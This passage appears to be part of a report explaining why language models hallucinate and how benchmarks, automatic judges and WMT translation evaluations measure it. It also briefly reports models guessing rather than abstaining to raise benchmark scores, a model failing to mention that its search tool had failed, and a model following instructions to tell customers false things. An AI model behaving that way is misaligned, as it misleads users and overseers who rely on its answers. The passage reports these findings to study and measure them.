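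To prove this, suppose the judge accepts a fraction $a$ of the possible errors. Each of these has a probability above $1/|E|$, so together they make up at least $a$ of the model's output. Suppose the judge also rejects valid statements that make up a fraction $b$ of the training text. About $b$ of a calibrated model's output must then fall below the threshold too. Little of that output can be valid, because $|V|$ statements with probabilities of at most $1/|E|$ have a total probability of at most $|V|/|E|$. The rest are errors. The model's error rate is therefore at least $a+b$ minus the two corrections, and the judge's is $(a+b)/2$, because valid statements and errors each count for half of the test.

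In the birthday example, a model with no information about a person gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects the true date. It makes this mistake on 20% of the valid half of the test, or 10% of all items. The inequality then gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.10 − 1/364, about 19.7%, close to the 19.9% found directly.

For arbitrary facts in general, the paper proves that with a probability of at least 99%

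$$\text{err}\ \ge\ sr-\frac{2}{\min|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

where $sr$ is the share of the $N$ training examples whose question appears exactly once with a real answer, and $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to a question, 364 for a birthday. With $sr=0.2$ and perfect calibration, 1,000 examples again guarantee nothing, because the third term is about 2.4. A million examples guarantee an error rate of at least 7.7%, and a billion guarantee 18.9%.

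Pre-training keeps $\delta$ small because it tends to make changes that lower the loss. If the model gave too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling up all their probabilities by the same factor would be such a change.

The general inequality also applies to errors that don't involve arbitrary facts, since a judge can fail for other reasons. DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 instead of 1 in ten trials. There is a rule for counting letters, but the model receives tokens such as "D" and "EEP" and applied the rule badly. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that spelled the word out first, counted correctly. For errors like this, the inequality links errors in writing to errors in judging, but it gives no figure until somebody measures the judging errors.

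### Why grading rewards guessing

These bounds apply to pre-trained models. Developers then train the models further, partly to reduce false statements, so the bounds alone don't explain why those statements persist. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* attributes this to the way developers test their models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit for "I don't know".

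Suppose two models can each reliably answer 70 of 100 questions. One declines to answer the remaining 30 and scores 70. The other guesses, gets three of the 30 right and scores 73, so it ranks higher despite making 27 false statements.

The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and to subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores zero. If the model's chance of being right is $c$, the expected score for answering is

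$$c-(1-c)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero when $c(1-t)>(1-c)t$. The $ct$ terms cancel, which leaves $c>t$, so answering is worthwhile only if the model's confidence exceeds the threshold.

| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 80% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.0 | Decline |

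At $t=0.75$, the cautious model still scores 70, but the guessing model drops from 73 to −8. These scores use a penalty of 3, which follows from the paper's formula, although the paper lists the penalty as 2. With a penalty of 2, guessing would raise the expected score at any confidence above 67%.

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in earlier versions of the American SAT and in several Indian entrance exams. The paper adds that the model should be told the threshold and that the penalty should be built into the benchmarks developers already compete on. It argues that special hallucination tests would do little while every other test still rewarded guessing.

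The arithmetic is sound, but the claim about causes is less secure. The count of benchmarks shows that an incentive exists, not how much of the problem it explains. Measuring that would require comparing models trained under both kinds of grading. Preference training could produce the same result without any benchmark, because raters may prefer a confident reply to an honest one. The remedy also depends on how accurately the model estimates its chance of being right. A model that assigns 95% confidence to a false date will give that date at all three thresholds in the table.

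### Do the premises hold for a chatbot?

Despite their paper's title, Kalai and Vempala write that their result does not mean hallucination is inevitable. The result applies to calibrated models, and the instruction and preference training that follows pre-training can undo calibration. In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pre-training and less so after reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers. These tests are only indirect evidence, because the theorem concerns a different kind of calibration that is very hard to measure in a real model.

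Abstention breaks the premise more directly. If the model in the birthday example answers "I don't know" for everyone who is absent from its data, it makes no errors. The theorem still holds, because the training text never contained "I don't know" and the model's output no longer matches that text. The miscalibration $\delta$ rises to 0.2, which lowers the bound to zero. A model can therefore be miscalibrated in the theorem's sense because it abstains when its data lacks the answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* makes the same point with a system that consists of a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and declines everything else. This system never hallucinates, but it would be too limited for most chatbot users.

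Experiments support the claim that miscalibration affects hallucination. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on facts about films, and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%, but it stayed below the share of once-seen facts because miscalibration also rose. Miao and Kearns then repeated as little as 5% of the training examples, which made the models overconfident about facts they had learned. This cut hallucination by up to 40% without reducing accuracy, and the reduction was significant in six of the eight configurations tested. They also fine-tuned transformers on short biographies, but all these models are very different from a commercial chatbot.

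Breaking calibration is not enough by itself, however. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, keep most of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions but drop calibration. They look instead at the *innovation rate*, the share of a model's output that goes beyond the statements in its training data. If there are at most $K$ true statements and $|U|$ statements missing from the data, then with a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$

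$$h\ \ge\ (\text{innovation rate})\times\left(1-\frac{K}{\varepsilon|U|}\right)$$

Suppose there are 1,000 times as many missing statements as true ones, and let $\varepsilon=0.05$. The bracket is then 0.98, so a model that innovates 10% of the time states falsehoods at least 9.8% of the time. More training data doesn't lower this minimum unless the model innovates less. In this framework, the minimum falls to zero only if the model never goes beyond its training data.

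This result is weaker than it sounds. The framework counts a statement as true only if it could occur in the source of the training text, and it gives the model no way to tell good new statements from bad ones. A correct sum that the source would never contain is therefore a hallucination. Real models, however, learn rules, and people correct their output. Das and Srivastava themselves suggest that such feedback could reduce hallucination without stopping innovation.

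Retrieval helps with arbitrary facts by putting them in the model's input. The bank customer's reversed top-up is as arbitrary as a birthday, but a model that has the account record doesn't have to guess. Kalai and Vempala think it is worthwhile to look facts up in a database even if its builders used only the training data. But retrieval can fail, and a chatbot whose training rewarded guessing may then guess. Retrieval also does little to prevent models from miscounting letters.

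Several kinds of error lie outside the singleton argument:

- Facts that appear many times. Kalai and Vempala point out that most published articles turn up repeatedly, in indexes and on their authors' web pages. Statistics alone therefore give no reason to invent references, which chatbots have notoriously done. Limited capacity may be to blame, since the model has to store a great deal else in its parameters.
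- Reasoning errors. There is no statistical reason to get arithmetic wrong, because a model can learn the rules. The Is-It-Valid inequality does apply here, but without a figure.
- Mistakes in the training text. The theorems assume there are none, so they leave out errors like the one about Australia's capital.
- Unfaithfulness to a given source. Nobody has to guess whether "twice a day" is in the original instructions. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical argument that such errors must occur, since a system that could detect them by comparison with the source could filter them out. So the bound doesn't explain why translations and summaries add or omit things.

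In *Hallucinations in LLMs*, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) sort the causes of hallucination by whether they arise in the data, in training or when the finished model runs. The mistranslation "The lawyer is mature" is an example of the last kind, because it came from greedy decoding.

### Other impossibility arguments, and the replies

The broadest claim is that every language model must give wrong answers to some questions. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli argued this in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), using the theory of what computers can calculate. They list all possible models and define a set of correct answers that differs from the first model's answer to question 1, the second model's answer to question 2, and so on, so every model on the list is wrong at least once. A more careful construction makes each of them wrong infinitely often.

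Suzuki, He, Tian and Wang replied in 2025 that such errors can be "statistically negligible", and this seems right. Even an infinite list of questions can come up very rarely. If users ask the first question on the list once in two million queries, the second once in four million, the third once in eight million and so on, only one query in a million will be on the list. The argument they were answering shows that no model is perfect, but not whether a chatbot is wrong 0.001% or 30% of the time.

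It also assumes that the model has to answer. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) examines models that may decline. A model that always declines never hallucinates, so what matters is how many questions it can be guaranteed to answer while avoiding every falsehood. The paper claims no new theorem, but it restates this trade-off in terms of known limits on which sets a program can separate. This limit is more relevant to users than one that assumes a forced answer, since a chatbot that declines too often is also useless.

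A separate line of work studies "generation in the limit", in which a program receives valid strings from an unknown language one at a time and must eventually produce only new, valid ones. "Language" here can mean any set of strings, such as all true statements of some type. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in 2024 that this is possible for every countable collection of languages, even if the program gets no feedback on its errors. Later papers found that for many collections, a program that avoids invalid strings has to leave out some valid ones. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) examines what changes if the program may hallucinate at a certain rate forever. Generation becomes possible for some collections only with this allowance, and remains impossible for others whatever rate is allowed. These results assume an endless supply of examples, so they don't give an error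 rate for a model trained on a fixed amount of text.

Other proofs are based on limited storage (*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, 2026) or on the openness of the world (*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, 2025). "Inevitable" has a different meaning in each of these proofs, and often means only that a model will get at least one of infinitely many questions wrong.

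### What the theorems can tell a user

Users can't calculate the bound for a commercial chatbot because it requires the share of once-seen facts in the training data, which companies rarely release, and the model's miscalibration, which is hard to measure even with full access. An estimate from one model also can't be reliably applied to another. Miao and Kearns found that the size of the effects varied so much between types of model and data that they studied only the direction of the effects, not exact coefficients.

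The bound is also an average over questions that resemble the training text. In the birthday example, a system with a 20% hallucination rate would make almost no errors for a user who asks only about well-known people, but would give a genealogist who asks about obscure people a wrong date nearly every time. Where the theoretical lower bound is zero, as it may be for references, the real rate can still be high, and only tests of the finished system can measure it.

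According to the theory, errors are most likely in details such as dates, amounts and the names of little-known people when these follow from no rule, appear in few documents or none, and are missing from the model's input. A reader can't identify these errors from the wording, because the model states a guessed date in the same form as a memorised one. An employee who reviews the chatbot's reply about the reversed top-up should therefore check the bank's records for the security check and the three working days, however plausible they sound.

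## Benchmark tests of chatbot answers

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for marking the responses. Running a chatbot on one gives an actual error rate, which the theorems about hallucination could not, but that rate applies only to those prompts and that rule. In 2026 one of the strongest models scored about 70% on a well-known test of facts, while the leading models scored 96 to 98% on a test of easy questions. To interpret either score, a reader needs to know what the prompts ask for and who or what marks the answers.

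### Short factual questions

The simplest tests ask for a single fact, such as a year or a name, without giving the model documents or a search tool. The best-known example is SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024. Its questions are meant to have one undisputed answer, and each was kept only if a second person independently found the same answer. A language model then compares each response with the stored answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Because people have already established the answers, this model only has to check for a match, for example by recognising that "the autumn of 1953" doesn't match "1954".

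Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview answered 70.2% of questions correctly on SimpleQA Verified, Google's revised version of SimpleQA, and 70.8% on AA-Omniscience, which covers 42 economically relevant fields. These figures come from *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, scored as low as 6.5%. SimpleQA consists of questions chosen because models of the time got them wrong, so the failure rate of roughly 30% does not apply to everyday questions. That 30% also includes both wrong answers and abstentions, which have very different consequences for a user.

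Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, shows why correct and incorrect answers need separate figures. On factual questions without search, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones. Its net score was slightly lower than that of Mythos 5, by less than the margin of error, and higher than that of every other Claude model. Mythos 5.1 is an improvement if only correct answers are counted, but its additional incorrect answers may make it less reliable for someone who acts on its answers without checking them.

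### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose two chatbots each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The cautious one says "I don't know" to 30 of the remaining 40 and gets 10 wrong, while the other always answers and gets 40 wrong. The table compares these invented models with two real ones, whose SimpleQA results OpenAI published in 2025 on its web page about *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

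| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct among answers given | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious (invented) | 60% | 10% | 30% | 86% | 50 |
| Guessing (invented) | 60% | 40% | 0% | 60% | 20 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% | −51 |

The two hypothetical models have the same accuracy, but an answer from the cautious model has a one-in-seven chance of being false, compared with two in five for the guessing model.

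The older model, o4-mini, scored two percentage points higher on accuracy than GPT-5-thinking-mini. It answered 51 more of every 100 questions, giving 2 more correct answers and 49 more wrong ones. It would be the better choice only for a user whom a correct answer helps about 25 times as much as a wrong one harms. That might be true of someone collecting ideas to look up later, but hardly of a patient asking about a dose.

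A low error rate can also be misleading if it comes mainly from abstaining. GPT-5-thinking-mini left more than half the questions unanswered, and more than half of the answers it did give were wrong. Because most benchmarks give no credit for abstentions, readers often have to look in a developer's technical documents for the separate rates of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

### What web search changes

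OpenAI's figures from 2024 and 2025 come close to the cleanest test of web search, in which one model answers the same questions with and without it. GPT-4o answered 38% of SimpleQA questions correctly without search, and a version built for web search answered 90% correctly. For the smaller GPT-4o mini, the score rose from 9% to 88%. These models are now old, and because the search versions were trained differently, search may not account for the whole gain. Still, the small model nearly matched the large one when both used search, which suggests that most of the failures without search came from missing facts.

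However, SimpleQA is an unusually favourable test for search, because its writers had to support every answer with a web page, so the answer was always online. No web page explains why a particular bank customer's top-up was reversed. Search also doesn't help much when the hard part is reasoning about the pages it returns, or when those pages disagree.

Search can also fail outright. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model gets a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool doesn't work. The test counts the final answers that don't mention this. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, left it out ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra when both used their maximum reasoning effort. The omission matters because a reader who believes the chatbot has just looked something up has less reason to check it.

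### Checking a long answer claim by claim

Most chatbot replies are longer than a name or a year, and a question such as "What should I know before refinancing my house?" has no single reference answer to compare them with. Developers therefore use another language model, often with web access, to check each reply for false claims. This model both identifies the claims and labels them true or false. If it relies on an inaccurate web page, it can mark a true claim as false or a false one as true.

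Error rates depend heavily on whether the developer counts claims or replies. According to Aigazine, OpenAI used an AI grader with web access to check replies to thousands of prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5.2 Thinking, a model from late 2025, got 0.8% of its claims wrong, but 5.8% of its replies contained at least one major error. For GPT-5.1 Thinking, the figures were 1.5% and 8.8%.

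Both numbers can be right because a reply contains many claims. If each claim has a 0.8% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error among $n$ claims is

$$1-0.992^{\,n}$$

If errors were independent, the chance that an answer contains at least one would reach 5.8% at between seven and eight claims and 27% at 40 claims, about the length of a short report. Real errors are not independent, since one wrong assumption can spoil a whole paragraph, and the published figure counts only major errors. Even so, a user who asks for a longer answer should expect more errors in it.

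OpenAI also tests its 2026 models on conversations that ChatGPT users had flagged as containing a factual error. The new model writes a fresh reply, and OpenAI checks whether that reply contains any error and whether it repeats the one the user reported. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, especially at the settings that allow the least time for reasoning. It also warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in ordinary use, because the flagged cases are those where models tend to go wrong.

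Tests built from conversations that users flagged may be too easy in one respect, because users can only report errors they notice. If a wrong dose looked right to the person who asked, it won't be in the test unless that person discovered the error later. Improvement on these tests is therefore good evidence about the errors people notice, but much weaker evidence about the ones they miss.

Some announcements give only a relative improvement. FeedBagel's *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* reports 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than the previous Instant model on prompts about subjects such as medicine, law and finance. On difficult conversations that users had flagged, the reduction was 37.3%. A cut of 52.5% could take the error rate from 40% to 19% or from 4% to 1.9%. A clinic might reasonably use a model with a 1.9% error rate if it did some checking,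 but should not use one with a 19% error rate.

### Faithfulness to a supplied document

When a chatbot has to answer from a supplied document, an answer counts as correct if it agrees with the document, even where the document is mistaken. This standard suits a bank's help pages or a patient leaflet, where the user wants to know what is in the text.

Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, used this design to compare languages. Their benchmark, MultiWikiQHalluA, consists of questions about Wikipedia articles in which the answer appears word for word. They trained a detector to mark the responses instead of having people do it. To create the training data, they had GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, rewrite each correct answer into a plausible false one, for instance by changing a name, date or amount, and mark the parts it had changed. For each language, they then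 fine-tuned mmBERT-small, a multilingual BERT-type encoder with 140 million parameters, on 4,000 questions with both the correct and the falsified answer, to label each token as supported or unsupported by the article.

Five models then answered 1,000 test questions in each of four languages. The table shows the share of answers in which the detector labelled at least one token unsupported.

| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
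|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3% | 6% | 13% | 27% |
| Cogito 32B | 1% | 6% | 9% | 18% |
| Cogito 70B | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. Every model did best in English and worst in Icelandic, the language with the least text available for training. The smallest model did much worse than the others, but size mattered less among the rest. Qwen3-14B had the lowest rate in German, below that of a model five times its size.

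Some of the gap may come from the detector's own errors. It labelled about 90% of tokens correctly in Danish and in German, in a test where half the answers were falsified. Thoresen and Smart give no such figure for English or Icelandic, and they warn that the detector may raise more false alarms in languages with less training text. The detector was also trained on errors that GPT-5-mini was instructed to write, which may differ from the errors these models make on their own.

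The tokenizer may also widen the gap. It splits words into more pieces in languages that were less common in its training data, and the detector can wrongly flag any of those pieces. Suppose it wrongly flags 2% of supported tokens, independently of one another. It would then flag 10% of correct answers that are five tokens long and 18% of those that are ten tokens long. Splitting could thus nearly double the measured rate without any additional hallucinations. But it could hardly explain the whole difference between 1% and 18% unless the Icelandic detector is also much less accurate than the English one. The order of the languages is therefore believable, but human annotators would need to confirm the exact ratios. All five models are also far weaker than the leading chatbots of late 2026, so their Icelandic rates can't be used to estimate the rates of those systems.

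*Honesty & Hallucinations* reports how a stronger model, Mythos Preview, did on ECLeKTic, a Google test whose questions come from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when Google collected them. When a question is asked in another language, the model has to use a fact it learned in the article's language. In a version covering 12 languages, Mythos Preview gave a wrong answer 12.1% of the time, the lowest rate in the comparison, partly because it often said it was unsure.

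Abstaining may be harder in a language that a model has partly learned. OpenAI points out on its page about *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a small model with no Māori can answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while a model with some Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. If abstaining is harder in such languages, error rates could be highest for those with enough training text for fluent sentences but too little for reliable facts.

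### Conversations in Hindi, Farsi and Mandarin

Replies in everyday conversation are harder to grade than answers to questions about a document. In *Investigating Hallucination in Conversations for Low Resource Languages*, Das, Hasan and colleagues (2025) used GPT-3.5 to translate two collections of everyday English conversations into Hindi, Farsi and Mandarin, and checked the translations by hand. Six models, including GPT-4o and some very small ones, then wrote replies. The researchers concluded that the models hallucinated very little in Mandarin and much more in Hindi and Farsi, and attributed the difference to the amount of training text in each language.

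Their conclusion agrees with the Icelandic result, but their measurements support it only weakly. They used three automatic scores: word overlap with a reference reply, a classifier's score for factual consistency, and a model's rating of whether two texts agree in meaning. These scores conflict. On one of the collections, GPT-4o's Hindi replies scored 99.9 out of 100 for factual consistency but 8.1 for agreement in meaning. GPT-3.5 scored higher there for agreement in meaning in Hindi (55.1) than in Mandarin (26.8), the reverse of the overall conclusion.

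The study also defines hallucination broadly. In one of its examples, GPT-3.5 responds to "how old are your kids?" by offering to help answer the question, which is useless but states nothing false. In small talk, a good reply can also differ completely from the reference, so low overlap is not proof of a bad reply. Das and colleagues recommend human evaluation as a next step, and without it their study is weak evidence for differences in factual reliability.

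### Asking again, and asking differently

The tests described so far ask each question once, but a chatbot that gets a question right may get it wrong on another try or when it is worded differently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The answers are short and objective, so marking them takes little judgement.

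The questions form 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variations with different wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Under the strict rule, a model has to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variations.

The five best of the 18 models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When one success in several tries was enough, they scored 100%. Under the strict rule, they averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal attributes the highest score to GPT-6.2 Astra. Another model solved nearly every family at least once but passed only 18.6% under the strict rule.

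Much of this drop is simple arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right with a probability of

$$0.97^4\approx0.885$$

The gap therefore comes from a small error rate adding up when a task has to succeed every time, not from a separate defect that single-try accuracy misses. A company that tries each question once before launching a customer-service bot will see an accuracy figure like 97%. Its customers will word the same question in many different ways, and the bot will answer a smaller share of questions correctly in every wording.

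Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a larger test with 2,876 short questions about images, also found consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that people find easy. People who type questions to a chatbot will therefore see fewer of these failures than people who photograph a medicine label or a form and ask what it says.

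Kelly and colleagues started from failures that had spread on social media. They kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if an ordinary person would find such a failure absurd. This selection makes the test harder than a random sample of simple requests, so the average of 85.8% is not a success rate for easy questions in general. The comparison between the single-try figure and the strict one is more robust because both come from the same questions.

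### Errors in the tests themselves

Some benchmark questions have a wrong answer in the answer key, which was one of Google's reasons for making SimpleQA Verified. Such mistakes hardly matter while models score 40%, but they set a ceiling as scores rise. If 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that is always right scores 97%, and a model that scores 99% must have reproduced some of the mistakes. OpenAI believes that HealthBench, its test of answers to health questions, is approaching such a ceiling. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both scored 95.5 on the part called HealthBench Consensus, although Astra scored higher on the harder parts.

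Contamination, by contrast, raises scores. Once a benchmark is on the web, its questions and answers can end up in the next model's training data, and the model can then score well from memory. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions for this reason and published only about a fifth of them. A model with web search could also find the answers during the test. Anthropic tests search with Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert questions, and its *System Card* includes a blocklist for that benchmark.

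Keeping questions secret has become harder for outside testers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that some of them withheld their private questions from Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic required all users to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. When testers went ahead, safety filters refused some prompts, for example about biology or cybersecurity, and passed others to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting score reflects two models and a filter rather than Fable 5 alone, though it may be close to what a customer gets.

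Automatic judges have preferences of their own, and length is the easiest to demonstrate. HealthBench awards points for each item on a list that a good answer should satisfy, so a longer answer has more chances to collect them. OpenAI's raw scores were 58.4 for GPT-5.5 and 56.9 for GPT-6 Astra, which would make the older model better. But GPT-5.5's answers averaged 2,313 characters and Astra's 1,760. OpenAI subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds the same amount for every 500 below:

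$$58.4-2.99\times\frac{313}{500}\approx56.5\qquad 56.9+2.99\times\frac{240}{500}\approx58.3$$

The adjustment is modest and reasonable, yet it reverses the order of the two models and puts Astra ahead. A reader who sees only one set of scores would not know this. Ordinary mistakes also affect published scores. OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench scores 19 days after publishing them because it had run the original test with the wrong configuration.

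The most serious limitation of benchmarks is that their questions differ from the ones people ask. Lamba and colleagues observe that hallucination benchmarks often cover a single task, such as question answering or summarising, and often lack outside knowledge to check the answers against. Real users leave out details, start from false assumptions and ask follow-up questions. The audits by journalists and doctors described later use more realistic questions.

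Factual tests also leave out the instructions that businesses give their chatbots. Anthropic found that when such instructions called for a false statement and the harm seemed low, Mythos 5.1 complied more often than other recent Claude models. A model could do well on every factual question in this section and still, if instructed, falsely tell a shop's customers that an offer ends tonight.

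## Expert evaluation of machine translations

A sentence can have many correct translations, so translations can't be graded against a list of right answers the way factual answers can. The most reliable substitute is to have people who read both languages mark the errors. The best-known evaluation of this kind takes place every year at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) analysed the judgements that WMT released in 2026 and found that human translations written from scratch scored higher on average than those of any machine system. A year earlier, human translations had reached the top group in only 6 of 15 language pairs. To interpret either result, a reader needs to know what the annotators marked and which texts they read.

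### Scoring a translation by hand

In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the more detailed of the two methods WMT uses, an annotator marks each error, gives it a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and rates it as major or minor. A formula then adds up penalty points. *REBEAL* (2026) lists weights of 1 point for a minor error (0.1 if it is in punctuation), 5 for a major error, and 25 for text that is not a translation at all.

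Suppose a German leaflet reads "Nehmen Sie morgens eine Tablette vor dem Essen. Rufen Sie uns an, wenn Sie Fieber bekommen." This means "Take one tablet in the morning before eating. Call us if you get a fever." A system translates it as "Take one tablet in the morning after eating. Call us, if you become a fever." An annotator might mark three errors:

| Marked text | Problem | Severity | Points |
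|---|---|---|---|
| after | "vor" means "before" | Major | 5 |
| become | "bekommen" means "get" | Minor | 1 |
| comma after "us" | English doesn't need it | Minor punctuation | 0.1 |

The penalty is 6.1 points, which WMT reports as a score of −6.1. Someone who reads only the English would notice "become a fever" and perhaps the comma, but would have no reason to question "after". The first two are errors of *fluency*, which is how natural a translation reads, while "after" is an error of *adequacy*, which is how fully a translation carries the meaning of the source. A better system might avoid both fluency errors but still write "after eating", producing a translation that reads naturally and scores −5.

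The weights are crude. A major error carries a 5-point penalty whether it tells a patient to take a tablet on the wrong side of a meal, such as before instead of after, or makes a dose a thousand times too high. Five clumsy word choices add up to the same penalty.

The simpler method is Error Span Annotation (ESA), which WMT25, the 2025 round, used for 14 of its 16 language pairs. The annotator marks major and minor errors without categorizing them, then scores the whole passage from 0 to 100. The instructions described 0 as broken, 33 as flawed, 66 as good and 100 as perfect (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). The score is a rating of overall quality, so an 80 doesn't mean that 80% of the sentences are correct.

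Annotators often disagree about these scores. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations between two annotators who scored the same passages. They ranged from 0.17 for Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, with only 0.23 for Chinese and 0.28 for Japanese. A researcher who re-examined the Serbian results found nonexistent words that nobody had marked and correct passages marked as errors. Some annotators had marked every word of a translation as wrong because it used the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, yet their scores for such passages ranged from 10 to 90. Averaging over many passages removes much of this noise, though not a preference that most annotators share, so WMT's ranking of systems is more reliable than its score for any one passage.

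### Automatic metrics and quality estimation

At WMT25, annotators averaged 23 to 101 seconds per passage, depending on the language pair. Developers who constantly test new versions can't wait for human evaluation, so they use automatic metrics.

The older metrics measure overlap with a human translation, called the reference. BLEU counts how many of the output's words and short word sequences also occur in the reference, and lowers the score of output that is too short. If the reference is "Take one tablet in the morning before eating", a dangerous translation that only changes "before" to "after" shares seven of its eight words and five of its seven two-word sequences with the reference. "Each morning, have a tablet before you eat" is correct, but it shares only three of its eight words and none of its two-word sequences.

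Newer metrics are trained on human scores. COMET-22, for example, is a multilingual BERT-type encoder fine-tuned on human judgements from earlier WMT rounds. It takes the source, the translation and a reference translation, and outputs a quality score.

*Quality estimation* needs no reference translation, so it also works on a letter that nobody has translated before. In CometKiwi, a typical example, the encoder processes the source and the translation together, so attention can connect "vor" with "after". A small added layer turns the resulting vectors into a score, and fine-tuning brings that score closer to the scores people gave. CometKiwi thus learns to predict the score an annotator would give, and it has little basis for scoring errors that were rare in the judgements it learned from.

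Kocmi and colleagues tested how CometKiwi's score changes when part of a translation is missing. Complete human translations scored 0.55 on average, compared with 0.38 for the first half of the same translations and 0.23 for the untranslated source text. Large omissions therefore lower the score, but a single wrong word in a long passage is much harder for the metric to detect.

A general LLM can also judge translations if a prompt asks it to mark errors and give a score, as an ESA annotator would. At WMT25, LLM judges were best at determining which of two systems was better overall. Lavie and colleagues report that these judges did worse on single passages than simple metrics that compare a translation with a reference. This surprised the organisers, who had no firm explanation.

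Scores for single passages matter most to someone who has one letter to check. Kanojia and colleagues compared three learned metrics with the WMT25 judgements. The best, MetricX, identified the better of two translations 58.3% of the time, where chance would give about 50%. Another, xCOMET, highlights the words it classifies as errors. In translations that annotators had rated highly but not flawless, it highlighted 45.8% of the errors they had marked, and only 19.8% of its highlights fell on a marked error. A checker who looked only at the highlights would miss more than half of the errors and spend most of the time on text that the annotators had accepted. Experiments covered later test whether quality estimation still helps users.

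### What experts found at WMT25

WMT25 covered 60 systems. Teams submitted 36 of them, and the organisers collected translations from 24 others, mostly LLMs and online translation services. The annotators were mainly professional translators and linguists, though students or paid bilingual workers from an online platform annotated some language pairs.

The organisers deliberately chose difficult texts. For news, social media and speech, they used a model to estimate from the source text alone how hard each document would be to translate, and kept the hardest ones. People then judged the half of the passages on which the systems' translations differed most. Speech received the lowest scores, but some of the errors may have come from the source texts, which were automatic transcripts containing mistakes, while the annotators compared the translations with the original video. The scores therefore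 can't be used as error rates for an ordinary email, but they can be used to compare systems that translated the same passages.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best machine system, or tied for best, in 14 of the 16 language pairs. Human translations ranked above it in four of those 14 (English into Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese, and Japanese into Chinese). Human translations ranked first or tied for first in six of the 15 pairs that included them. For English into Russian, human translations scored 70.5 and Gemini scored 83.4.

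These results don't show that Gemini translates better than a careful professional. Agencies supplied the human translations, and Kocmi and colleagues point out that these had not necessarily been edited as a sworn or published translation would be. Marking errors also gives no credit for good style. When the researcher who re-examined the Serbian results also marked exceptionally idiomatic passages, these made up about 4% of the words in the human translation and 3.5% in Gemini's, though Gemini still did better on errors.

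### A first place that people did not confirm

There were so many entries that the organisers used automatic metrics to decide which systems people would judge. These metrics ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT, a model with 7 billion parameters, first in every language pair but one. The annotators ranked it between eighth and twelfth for Japanese and fifth for Icelandic. Its Icelandic score was 63.2, compared with 77.6 for Gemini and 87.5 for the human translation.

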